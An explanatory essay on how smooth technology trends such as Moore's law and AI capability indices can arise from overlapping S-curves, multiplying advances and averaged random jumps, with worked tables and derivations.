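# How Smooth Technology Trends Can Arise from Discontinuous Breakthroughs

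## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Measures of technological progress, such as the number of transistors on a chip, often follow smooth curves for decades, even though the technologies behind them rarely do. A new design usually performs badly at first, improves fast once engineers understand it, and stalls near a physical or economic limit. These abrupt advances can still add up to a smooth total, whether they come one after another or many at once.

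An invented chart shows four technologies, A to D, that do the same job. Each has a performance ceiling ten times its predecessor's (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units). Each reaches half its ceiling ten years after its predecessor reached half of its own.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 | under 0.1 | 9.2 |
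| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 92 | 76 | 5.5 | 92 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 924 | 759 | 924 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 45 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 9,241 | 9,241 |

On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the last column lies close to a straight line that rises tenfold per decade. The line is never off by more than about 40%. But no single technology grew that way. D, for example, was below 1% of its ceiling in year 30 and above 90% of it in year 45.

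### Sigmoids, components and aggregates

Each of the four technologies follows a sigmoid, or S-curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, define it as a curve that starts close to zero, rises faster and faster until an inflection point, and then rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic function:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t0)/s))

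Here t0 is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling, and s is the width, which sets how long the rise takes. The curve takes about 4.4 times s to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In the invented chart s is two years, so each technology makes most of its progress in just under nine years. Multiplying f by a number L changes the ceiling from 1 to L.

A logistic curve grows at the rate y(1 − y/L)/s, where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and s sets the timescale. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is very nearly exponential. As y approaches L, that term and the growth rate fall towards zero. An observer who has only early data can therefore estimate the initial growth rate fairly well but the ceiling hardly at all. Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme example, a family of sigmoids that grow exactly exponentially up to half their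 ceiling and slow down only after that. Four of these curves, with ceilings from 0.5 to 5, coincide until the lowest begins to bend, so an observer could not tell them apart before then even with perfect measurements.

People who study technology use both shapes. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, found that S-curves are the most widely used, most commonly the logistic curve and an asymmetric relative, the Gompertz curve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which the performance of individual technologies improves exponentially over the long term, by a constant percentage each year. Part of the conflict probably arises because a "technology" can be either one design with its own limits or a whole domain in which designs replace each other.

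A component is one technology, method, skill or learner whose progress contributes to an overall measure. An aggregate is that overall measure, which may be the sum, average or product of many components or, as in the invented chart, the best value among them. The same thing can be either, depending on what is being studied. A jet engine is a component in the history of aircraft speed, but it is an aggregate for an engineer studying its compressor, fuel and turbine blades.

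### Jumps and discontinuities

A jump is a gain by one component that is large for the time it takes, judged at the resolution of the data. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a rise in a measure above its own past trend. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have taken to reach the same gain.

The method for measuring discontinuities comes from AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence relevant to the future of AI. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classifies discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large.

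The result depends on which trend the researcher fits to the past data. If the same measure had been growing exponentially, by a third of one percent a year, the step from 600 to 800 would have been worth about 86 years of progress, and the discontinuity would shrink to 81 years. AI Impacts treats past trends as linear or exponential unless they are clearly something else, and leaves the choice to judgement. Its method also subtracts the time that actually passed, so if a measure stays flat for a century and then jumps back to its earlier trend, the jump does not count as a discontinuity.

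A jump therefore need not be a discontinuity. Between years 35 and 40 of the invented chart, D surges and the best available performance rises from 924 to 5,000. At tenfold per decade, that gain would take a little over seven years. It took five, so the discontinuity is about two years, far below the threshold. The past trend already included surges like this one. A thousandfold gain in the same five years would have been a discontinuity of 25 years.

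The first unit of any product takes the number in existence from zero to one, which by this arithmetic equals infinitely many years of past progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately, since every measure that begins at zero must have such a jump.

### What makes a curve look smooth

How smooth a trend looks depends as much on three choices made in drawing the chart as on the progress the chart records.

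One is the time resolution. Read once a decade from year 10 to year 40, the invented table gives 5, 50, 500 and 5,000, a perfect exponential. Read every five years, it shows growth by a factor of just under 2, then more than 5, then just under 2 again. Real records behave in the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single capability score, estimated from many benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. The research institute Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. At finer resolution, the best score rises in uneven steps. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by about six points in December 2024, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points in October 2025, a step well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI also notes that GPT-4 held the top position for roughly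 a year from March 2023. After GPT-4 lost it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Any record of a best value rises in steps at fine enough resolution, because the best value stays the same until something beats it.

Analysts can also choose where to place a bend in the line. In another analysis of the index, Epoch AI places it in April 2024, when the pace rises from about 8 points a year to about 15, instead of starting a new line that September with the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer).

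The scale matters at least as much. A doubling covers log10(2), or about 0.30, of a power of ten, so it takes up 3% of the height of a logarithmic chart that spans ten powers of ten. A technology could double in performance overnight and the reader would see only a small notch. On a linear scale, the last doubling before the top of the chart fills the whole upper half. The invented series looks steady on a logarithmic chart, but on a linear axis that runs to 10,000 it gets only 9% of the way up in 35 years and then reaches the top within a decade. Both charts are correct, but the logarithmic one shows ratios and the linear one shows amounts. A reader who cares about amounts, such as tonnes lifted or people out of work, can therefore face an abrupt change even when the logarithmic trend looks perfectly straight.

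Whether progress looks smooth can also depend on how it is measured. For the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts lists eight possible measures of progress, including cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, cost of production and number of injuries to workers. A new machine might double the laboratory figure at once but lower costs only gradually, as factories bought it.

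Progress that is steady on one measure can look abrupt on another. Epoch AI, for example, fits a logistic curve that links each benchmark's score to a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the ECI climbs steadily, the expected score on any one benchmark follows an S-curve that starts low, rises steeply and levels off near the maximum score.

Something similar affects the best-known trend in AI, the time horizons published by METR, a research non-profit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with human time, rather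 than assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

### Two inferences

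People who argue from smooth trends often confuse two inferences. The forward inference is that many abrupt advances can add up to a smooth trend. The backward inference is that if a trend is smooth, the advances underlying it were gradual.

The forward inference holds under certain conditions on the timing and relative size of the advances. The backward inference is invalid on its own, because very different sets of components can produce the same aggregate. A single technology that improved by a constant 26% a year would also give 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 at ten-year intervals, and nobody could tell from those four numbers whether one technology or four had produced them. The conclusion may still be true in a given case, but establishing it requires data on the components.

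Abrupt parts can produce a smooth whole by two routes. The first is succession, in which each new technology carries progress on when the previous one stalls. The envelope curve traces the best performance reached by any of these technologies, as in the last column of the table. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, describes the airspeed record as the work of three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. According to the post, the trend ended because the last generation, the ramjet, topped out at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a successor, so the record still stands. Succession keeps a trend smooth only if the next technology is ready in time and brings a gain of roughly the usual size.

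Averaging can produce a smooth trend even when the jumps don't arrive in an orderly sequence. Suppose that a hundred pupils each grasp long division in a single afternoon, on dates scattered over a school year. Each pupil's record shows a sudden jump, but the class average rises one percentage point at a time, which looks smooth from a distance. The irregularities cancel because the jumps are many, small compared with the total, and independent of each other. If all the pupils learned on the day a new teacher arrived, the average would jump too. It would also jump if one pupil's result counted for half of the average, however many other pupils there were.

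### Why forecasters of AI care

Much of the argument about where AI is heading relies on trends of this kind. METR's chart shows time horizons growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that it helped spur campaigns for slower AI development. Extending the line into the future assumes that the sources of growth will continue. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes that assumption explicit. It models capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the language model itself and one for its training in reasoning, and interprets METR's forecast as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving as old ones level off. The paper considers an early plateau plausible, but Astral Codex Ten ranks its analysis first among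 mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten.

Forecasters also use past trends to judge whether AI might change suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collected historical cases to assess whether AI performance is likely to see a discontinuity. A large enough discontinuity on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), could give one company or government a decisive lead, or concentrate the risk in a single moment of deployment. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because discontinuities of more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare on the measures people care about, and it finds no convincing reason to expect AGI to be an exception. Its base rate describes departures from measured trends. It doesn't measure how often the individual methods underneath those trends jump,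 and such jumps could be frequent even in a field with no discontinuities.

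## How a few S-curves in sequence can trace a steady exponential

S-curves must overlap to add up to a smooth line. If each technology finishes its rise long before the next one begins, the total is a staircase. *The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the roughly exponential progress of computer hardware over several decades as "the superposition of multiple S-curve trajectories". That description leaves open how much the curves must overlap and how regular their timing must be. Both questions have exact answers if the curves are logistic and arrive at regular intervals.

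### Equal steps

In the simplest case, each technology adds the same amount H to the total, following a logistic curve of width s, and the midpoints of the curves are D years apart. A country's generating capacity would grow this way if its government completed one programme of identical power stations after another and never closed any. The total rises by H every D years, so its average slope is H/D. The next step is to calculate how much the slope varies within each D-year cycle.

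The slope of a single logistic step is a bell-shaped bump:

H/(4s) × sech²((t − t0)/(2s))

Here sech is the hyperbolic secant. The bump reaches its peak of H/(4s) at the midpoint t0, and the area under it is H. The slope of the total is the sum of all these bumps, so it repeats every D years. Any smooth repeating curve equals a constant plus sine waves with periods D, D/2, D/3 and so on. The constant is the average slope, H/D.

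A standard result called Poisson summation lets us calculate the strength of the wave of period D/k in the whole train of bumps from how much of that wave a single bump contains. Successive bumps are D years apart, which is exactly k periods of the wave, so their contributions add up. If a wave doesn't fit a whole number of times into D years, the contributions fall out of step from one bump to the next and cancel.

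How much of a wave one bump contains depends on the bump's width. A bump much narrower than the wave sits on a single crest and contributes in full. One that stretches over several crests and troughs contributes almost nothing, because the crests and troughs cancel. For the logistic bump, the result is:

slope at time t = (H/D) × [1 + 2 Σ a_k cos(2πkt/D)]

a_k = x_k / sinh(x_k), where x_k = 2π²ks/D

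The sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and t is measured from the midpoint of any step. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(x), grows almost exponentially once x passes about 2, so a_k shrinks rapidly as the steps widen.

The same identity appears in the theory of water waves. Leitner and Mikikits-Leitner (2013), in *Nonlinear differential identities for cnoidal waves*, write a cnoidal wave, which is periodic, both as a row of evenly spaced sech² pulses and as a series of cosines whose coefficients have the form k/sinh(k × constant). They credit the equivalence to Whitham and Boyd, who derived it independently in 1984, Boyd by Poisson summation. The two extremes they describe also apply to technology. Narrow pulses appear as separate surges, while wide ones merge into a nearly constant level with a faint cosine variation around the average.

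| s/D | Time from 10% to 90% of a step | Slope, as a multiple of its mean | Largest departure of the total from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 D | 0.13 to 2.5 | 18% of a step |
| 0.25 | 1.1 D | 0.86 to 1.14 | 2.3% of a step |
| 0.5 | 2.2 D | 0.998 to 1.002 | 0.03% of a step |

At s/D = 0.1, each technology makes most of its progress in less than half the interval between midpoints, and then little happens until the next one takes off. At 0.25, the main rise lasts slightly longer than that interval, so each technology takes off as its predecessor levels off. The slope then stays within about 14% of its average. At 0.5, the variation is about 0.2%, too small to detect in ordinary technology data.

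Smoothness is therefore very sensitive to overlap. Between s/D = 0.2 and s/D = 0.5, each extra 0.1 cuts the variation in slope by a factor of about five. If a field's technologies took twice as long to mature but arrived at the same interval, its trend could change from an obvious staircase to an almost straight line.

Overlap can't smooth an instantaneous advance, though. With s = 0, every a_k equals 1, and the total is a staircase that deviates from the straight line by up to half a step, even if the advances arrive at regular intervals. Overlap hides the individual S-shapes when each advance takes about as long as the gap between advances. Sudden advances remain visible unless the data are too coarse to show them or the steps are small compared with the range of the chart.

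### Steps that grow

Equal steps give a straight line on an ordinary axis. For a straight line on a logarithmic axis the steps have to grow, so let each technology's ceiling be r times its predecessor's, as in the invented chart, and let the series extend indefinitely in both directions. After D years, every technology stands exactly where its predecessor stood, but r times as high:

total(t + D) = r × total(t)

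The total grows by a factor of r every D years, so its average growth rate is ln(r)/D. The shape of the individual curves affects only how the growth rate varies within each cycle.

In the invented chart r is 10, D is ten years and s is two years. The growth rate is ln(10)/10, or 23% a year with continuous compounding, which is the same as 26% from one year to the next. The sum of the technologies stays within about 8% of a pure exponential. It is 7.7% above when a technology passes its midpoint and about 7.5% below roughly halfway between two midpoints. Poisson summation gives the size of this wobble too, as a share of the total. It is approximately:

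2 sin(πs ln(r)/D) / sinh(2π²s/D)

Overlap matters as much here as it did for equal steps. If s were one year instead of two, the total would range from 34% below the exponential to 41% above it.

Growth in real technologies can be bumpy. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted a sum of logistic curves to the number of transistors per square millimetre and found six waves. On average, density rose roughly tenfold in each wave over about nine years. The waves' mean growth constant, 0.8 a year, implies a width s of about 1.25 years and an s/D of about 0.14. With that much overlap, the formula predicts visible pauses, and Burg and Ausubel found at least three years of negligible growth after each surge.

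The succession also requires each technology's early growth rate, 1/s, to exceed the total's growth rate, ln(r)/D. A new technology that starts smaller than the total and grows more slowly will never catch up. In the invented chart, the early growth rate is 50% a year, well above the total's 23%.

When two successive technologies are both in early exponential growth, the later one has a ceiling r times as high but is D years further back on its curve, so its contribution is r/exp(D/s) times that of the earlier one. In the invented chart this ratio is 10/exp(5), or about 0.07, so each generation further into the future contributes about fifteen times less today. If the condition failed and the ratio were above 1, technologies centuries away would outweigh those in use, and the sum would be infinite. In a finite list, the last technology would dominate from the start, so the total would follow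 that technology's slow early growth and no succession would take place.

With tenfold steps every ten years, the width s can be at most about 4.3 years, so a technology has to get from 10% to 90% of its ceiling within about 19 years. The width has to be small enough for each new technology to grow faster than the trend, but large enough for the curves to overlap.

### Why one late successor matters

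The total stays within 8% of an exponential even though only one or two technologies supply most of it at any time. With r = 10, a mature technology supplies 90% of the total until its successor takes off, because its predecessors add only a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on of its output. Even during a changeover, two technologies supply more than 85%. A late technology therefore affects the total much more than one late learner affects the average in the class of a hundred pupils, which falls by only one percentage point, because no other technology is large enough to make up for the delay.

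The next table adds up the technologies in the invented chart, along with smaller ones before A and larger ones after D. It also shows what happens if B, which is due to reach its midpoint in year 20, runs into problems.

| Year | All on schedule | Only B five years late | B and all later ones five years late | No successor to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
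| 20 | 68 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| 25 | 185 | 143 | 68 | 11 |
| 30 | 682 | 675 | 185 | 11 |
| 35 | 1,853 | 1,852 | 682 | 11 |

If the whole sequence is delayed by five years, perhaps because each technology builds on the one before, growth resumes at the old rate but stays five years behind. At tenfold growth per decade, the delay leaves the total permanently lower by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. (The ratio in the table varies between about 2.7 and 3.7 because both series fluctuate.) If only B is late, the shortfall is temporary. It peaks at a factor of about 2.7 shortly before year 20, and C has almost closed it by year 30.

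A successor of the wrong size can push the total as far off trend as a late one can. If B's ceiling were three times A's instead of ten times, and every later technology built on that lower base, the total would end up a factor of 3.3 below trend.

The total gives little early warning of any of this. In year 10, the series with no successor is only about 10% below the healthy one, hardly more than the normal wobble. By year 15 the gap is an obvious 44%, but the three troubled series are still within about 12% of each other. An observer would then know that something had gone wrong with B, but could not tell from the total whether B was late or would never come. Watching B directly would help only partly, because the early growth of a logistic curve reveals little about its ceiling.

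A long smooth trend therefore needs a long series of new technologies, each arriving on time. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) calls it remarkable that the many techniques behind Moore's law "all appeared right on time" for the next doubling. This may be partly because the industry was aiming for the trend. According to Muir and colleagues, chip makers used Moore's law to plan their research and development cycles. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* also quotes Carver Mead, who made several early studies of the law and attributed it to human belief, because people put energy into things they expect to happen.

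With a shared timetable, a company can see which step is running late and spend more on it. This makes it less of a coincidence when several successive technologies arrive on time. But a timetable can only speed up a technology that is physically possible, so it doesn't guarantee the next one.

### Advances that multiply

The gains from many advances multiply, rather than adding up or replacing one another. If a better index halves the time a computer search takes, and a better search rule halves it again, the search takes a quarter of the original time. Muir and colleagues describe progress of this general kind in programs that match DNA fragments to a reference genome. The running time of these programs has fallen roughly in line with Moore's law, through a series of separate advances in indexing and search.

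A multiplying advance can be written as a factor 1 + g × f(t), where f is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 and g sets the size of the gain. The factor is 1 before the advance and 1 + g after it, so g = 1 means a doubling. Ge and colleagues use this form for the effect of reasoning training on AI models, and fix the factor at 1 for models without such training.

If each advance multiplies performance by 1 + g, it adds a step of height ln(1 + g) on a logarithmic scale. A new advance every D years then gives an average growth rate of ln(1 + g)/D. The steps are equal again, but this time on a logarithmic axis, so progress is exponential even if no advance brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

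The steps are slightly gentler than logistic ones. If t counts from the midpoint of f, a single factor contributes this much to the growth rate:

[f(t + s ln(1 + g)) − f(t)] / s

This is a logistic bump when g is small. As g grows, the bump develops a flat top and lengthens by about s × ln(1 + g) years, which makes the total smoother. If an advance that doubles the total arrives every two years, with a width s of six months, the total grows by 41% a year on average and stays within about 1.5% of a pure exponential.

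With tenfold factors, ten-year intervals and a width of two years, the product stays within about 8% of its exponential, almost exactly as the sum does in the invented chart. An observer could not tell from the shape of the total whether each technology had replaced the last or improved on it.

When a technology's performance is the product of successive factors, every past factor keeps its full effect, and growth continues only as long as new factors arrive. If an expected doubling never comes, performance stays at half its trend permanently, but this need not delay the other factors. A field that grows through many modest factors therefore depends less on any one of them than a field that needs a tenfold successor every decade. If the factors arrive at random times, the steadiness of growth depends on their number as well as their overlap.

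The 1 in the factor is essential. A plain sigmoid starts near zero, so a product of plain sigmoids grows fastest at first and slows each time one of them saturates. A theorem by Ge and colleagues covers this case.

### The best of several technologies

A record, such as the highest airspeed, depends only on the best technology at each moment. *Big and Small* (2010) describes the classic case of particle accelerators, in which the energy reached by each technology grew exponentially up to a ceiling, and the envelope of all the curves was also exponential.

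In the invented chart, B overtakes A about halfway through year 16, when both perform at 9.4 units. The frontier is continuous there because B must match A before passing it. However, the frontier's growth rate jumps from A's 3% a year to B's 45%, which appears on the chart as a kink, or sharp corner. A long record consists of arches that meet at such kinks.

The kinks also explain why the best-available column of the invented chart deviates from its straight line by almost 40%, while the sum of the same technologies stays within 8%. At the moment of overtaking, A and B are equal, and the sum includes both while the record counts only one. A measure of total output will therefore look smoother than a measure of the best performance, even when both describe the same technologies.

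The frontier has a kink instead of a jump only if the record includes the new technology's early, weaker versions. Suppose B's developers had kept it in the laboratory until year 20. The best available performance would have stayed just below 10 units, then risen to 50 on the day of release. That jump would only return the frontier to its old trend, so it would not be a discontinuity. The measured frontier can also jump if researchers test a new technology only after it has become competitive, even though the technology itself improved gradually. And if the first working version of a technology already beats the incumbent by a wide margin, the frontier will jump even if the record is complete.

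## When many independent jumps average out, and when they do not

Breakthroughs rarely arrive on a regular schedule. If they arrive at random, several may come in one year and none in the next, and overlap between their S-curves smooths over only the shorter gaps. Over longer periods, the steadiness of total progress depends on how many advances there are and how similar their contributions are in size.

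### How much random jumps fluctuate

Suppose jumps arrive independently at an average rate of L a year, and their sizes vary around a mean m. The coefficient of variation, c, is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by m. It is 0 if all jumps are the same size.

Over T years, the expected number of jumps is LT and the expected progress is LTm. To find how far actual progress strays from that figure, divide the T years into very short intervals of length dt. Each interval contains a jump with probability L dt and almost never contains two. It therefore contributes a variance of L dt times the average squared jump, which is m²(1 + c²). The intervals are independent, so their variances add up to LTm²(1 + c²). Taking the square root and dividing by the expected progress gives:

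relative fluctuation = √[(1 + c²)/(LT)]

The 1 comes from the random number of jumps and the c² from their unequal sizes. If the jumps arrived at regular intervals, only the c² term would remain.

At four jumps a year, a five-year period has 20 jumps on average. If the jumps are all the same size, progress typically differs from its expected value by 1/√20, or 22%. If their sizes vary with c = 2, the difference is typically √(5/20), or 50%, so one five-year period could easily bring three times as much progress as the next. The table gives the same calculation for other periods.

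| Period | Expected jumps | Equal jumps (c = 0) | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 50% | 71% | 112% |
| 5 years | 20 | 22% | 32% | 50% |
| 25 years | 100 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

The same process therefore looks erratic from year to year and fairly steady from one generation to the next. Halving the fluctuation takes four times as many jumps.

These percentages apply to the amount of progress in a period, and the level itself is less predictable. Suppose each jump multiplies performance by 1.1. An average period of twenty jumps would multiply it by 6.7, but a period one standard deviation below average would multiply it by only 4.4, and one standard deviation above by 10.3. Later jumps don't correct for earlier deviations, so even as the average growth rate becomes steadier over time, the distance from the original trend line tends to grow with the square root of time. A succession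 of technologies on a fixed timetable doesn't drift in this way.

### The effective number of jumps

A simple count of advances can be misleading, because a few large ones may supply most of the progress. The effective number of jumps corrects for this:

effective number = (sum of the jump sizes)² / (sum of the squared jump sizes)

Consider a field with ten advances of size 1 and one of size 10. The sizes add up to 20 and their squares to 110, so the effective number of advances is 20²/110, or about 3.6, even though there were eleven. If the large advance had been ten advances of size 1, the effective number would have been 20.

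When jumps arrive at random, the relative fluctuation is roughly one divided by the square root of the effective number of jumps. In this example it is 52%, compared with 30% for eleven equal jumps. Similarly, twenty jumps with c = 2 average out only about as well as four equal ones.

If a single jump supplies a share p of all the progress, the effective number of jumps can't exceed 1/p², however many small jumps supply the rest. A breakthrough that accounts for half of a field's progress therefore caps the effective number at four.

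### Steady growth from random leaps

Economists have used averaging of this kind to explain how an economy can grow steadily when its individual industries don't. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) models an economy with a continuum of products, so many that each is infinitely small compared with the whole. Each product has its own "quality ladder", and every step up the ladder multiplies its quality by the same factor, λ. Entrepreneurs race to bring out the next version of each product. They succeed at random, at a rate ι per product per year that depends on how much research they do.

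Any one product stays the same for years and then leaps. But the law of large numbers applies across the continuum, so in any short interval a fixed fraction of the products improves, although not the same ones each time. An index of consumption, adjusted for quality, then grows at a constant rate:

g = ι × ln(λ)

If each step improves a product by 20% and each product improves once every ten years on average, the economy grows by 0.1 × ln(1.2), or about 1.8% a year, even though about 90% of products don't improve in any given year. The aggregate growth rate also doesn't reflect how much products differ. After 50 years, the average product has improved five times, but about 4% of products have improved at most once, and about 3% have improved ten or more times.

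A real economy has a finite number of products, so some noise remains. With these figures, a hundred equally important products would produce about ten leaps a year, and annual growth would fluctuate by about 32% of its average. With 10,000 products the fluctuation would be about 3%.

Grossman and Helpman built every condition for averaging into their model. Consumers spend the same share of their budget on every product, all steps are the same size, and success in one race to improve a product has no effect on the others. The leaps also never run out. Whoever improves a product takes over its market and earns profits until someone else improves it again, so outsiders always have a reason to attempt the next step, which is as hard and as profitable as the last. The model therefore proves that random leaps can produce steady growth. Whether they do so in a particular field depends on how closely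 the field resembles the model.

### When a few jumps dominate

Averaging works much less well when jump sizes have a heavy tail. In the standard case, a power law, the probability that a jump is larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−ζ), where ζ is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes giant jumps more common. If ζ is 2 or less, the variance of jump sizes is infinite, so the coefficient of variation has no finite value. Estimates of it from past data tend to rise as larger jumps occur.

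*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) analyzes how yearly shocks to firms affect the whole economy when firm sizes follow a power law. The same mathematics applies to technology if jump sizes take the place of firm sizes. With N firms and a tail exponent ζ between 1 and 2, fluctuations in the total shrink in proportion to N^(−(1 − 1/ζ)), more slowly than the usual N^(−1/2).

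The reason is the size of the largest firm. Among N firms, it is typically about N^(1/ζ) times as large as the smallest, while the total grows in proportion to N. With ζ = 1.5, the largest firm's share therefore falls only as N^(−1/3), and so does the fluctuation of the total. Cutting the fluctuation by a factor of ten then takes a thousand times as many firms, compared with a hundred times as many if firm sizes had a finite variance. At ζ = 1, known as Zipf's law, the fluctuation falls as 1/ln(N), so going from a thousand firms to a million only halves it.

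When the exponent ζ is below 1, adding more jumps doesn't make the series smoother, because the largest jump's share of the total doesn't shrink toward zero. By the rule of thumb that Gabaix uses for ranking firms, the i-th largest of N jumps is about (N/i)^(1/ζ) times the size of the smallest. With ζ = 0.5, the second largest is a quarter of the size of the largest and the third is a ninth, so the largest makes up about 61% of the total whether there are a hundred jumps or a million.

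A steady record is also less reassuring when jump sizes have a heavy tail, even though it could look as steady as a record of thin-tailed jumps. If the tail exponent is 1.5 and a field has had a large number N of jumps, the probability that the next N include one more than twice as large as the biggest so far is 1/(1 + 2^1.5), or about 26%. For a hundred jumps with exponentially distributed sizes, which have a thin tail, the same probability is about 2%.

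Shocks to individual firms can matter for the whole economy when firm sizes have a heavy tail, although economists have usually concluded that they can't matter much. Gabaix estimates that the growth of a large American firm varies by about 12% a year. If the economy consisted of a million equal firms with independent shocks, total output would vary by only 0.012% a year, far below the actual figure of around 1%. But the sizes of American firms closely follow Zipf's law. In simulations with a million firms whose sizes follow this law, the median economy fluctuated by 1.4% a year, about as much as an economy of 70 equal firms would.

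Gabaix calls such an economy "granular", because a few large firms determine how it moves. In 2000, for example, Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's economic growth. For the United States, he took the 100 largest firms, subtracted their average growth from each firm's own growth, and weighted each difference by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The resulting series accounted for about a third of the year-to-year variation in GDP growth.

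That estimate depends on separating a firm's own shocks from shocks that many firms share. If the largest firms react more strongly than others to events that affect every firm, the method can count a common shock as an individual one. Gabaix also controlled for firm size and the average growth of each firm's industry, and got similar results, but he acknowledges that there is no general solution.

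The theory also assumes that large firms are about as volatile, in percentage terms, as small ones. New Walmart supermarkets are exposed to the same shocks as the rest of the company, so opening more of them doesn't reduce Walmart's percentage volatility. If a large firm instead behaved like a collection of independent small ones, it would add no more noise to the total than those small firms would separately. The data Gabaix cites are much closer to equal percentage volatility than to the decline with size that independence would produce.

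Large technologies can fall anywhere between these extremes. A technology that supplies half of a field's progress will make the total lumpy if that half arrives in one leap. If it arrives through thousands of independent refinements, the technology's contribution grows smoothly, and each refinement should count separately toward the effective number.

But dividing a field into more components on paper doesn't make it smoother. Gabaix describes a dispute between the economists Michael Horvath and Bill Dupor about a model in which shocks to 36 sectors produced sizeable fluctuations in the whole economy. Dupor objected that with a hundred times as many sectors, the fluctuations would be ten times smaller. According to Gabaix, that is true if all the sectors are small, but if their sizes are heavy-tailed, a few large ones remain no matter how finely the economist divides the rest.

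### When jumps come together

Independence matters as much as size. Take N components that each fluctuate around their own trend with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of their average is:

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first does not change, so the noise never falls below √ρ times that of a single component. With a correlation of 0.1, ten components reduce the noise to 44% of one component's, and a thousand reduce it to 32%, which is almost the minimum. Adding more components at this correlation would never reduce the noise below that of ten independent ones.

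The extreme case appears in an earlier model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which Grossman and Helpman wanted to improve on. In that model, researchers across the whole economy compete in a single race, and each success improves every product at once. With the same figures as before, a 20% improvement every ten years on average, long-run growth is still 1.8% a year, but there is no growth at all in about nine years out of ten. Having more products doesn't make growth smoother, because they all improve at the same time.

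Even a correlation that looks negligible can matter in a large aggregate. Among the 100 largest American firms, Gabaix found an average correlation of 0.023 between the growth rates of sales per employee, and he concludes that most variation at the level of a single firm is specific to that firm. But if every firm fluctuated by 12% a year and shared shocks caused all of that correlation, averaging any number of equal firms would still leave fluctuations of about 1.8% a year, which is 12% times the square root of 0.023. This is an upper estimate, because Gabaix didn't subtract the firms' average growth before calculating the correlation, so part of it may reflect steady growth shared by the firms.

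Correlation and dominant components can also have the same origin. Gabaix describes a model he built with Vasco Carvalho in which all shocks start in individual firms and spread through links between them. The firms then move together, and a statistician would attribute over 90% of the variation in output to a common factor, even though that factor is the sum of the firms' own shocks, weighted by size. In technology, a better chip could have a similar effect, because a jump in that one component raises the performance of everything that runs on it.

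Progress can be smooth even when technologies share a cause. If a hundred technologies depend on the price of electricity, and that price falls steadily, the whole group will improve steadily. The correlation in the formula measures only the extent to which the components depart from their trends together.

### When one part holds back the rest

The calculations so far add up gains, which is the wrong model if a system can perform only as well as its weakest part. For example, if a canal has ten equally narrow locks and engineers widen each one on a random date over a decade, the number of widened locks rises by about one a year. But the maximum width of a boat that can travel the whole canal stays the same until they widen the last lock, on average about nine years in, and then rises all at once.

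Adding more components does not smooth the trend here. With a hundred locks, the last one would open even closer to the end of the decade, and the whole gain would still arrive in one jump. An observer who tracked the average width of the locks would see smooth progress and might wrongly predict that larger boats would appear gradually.

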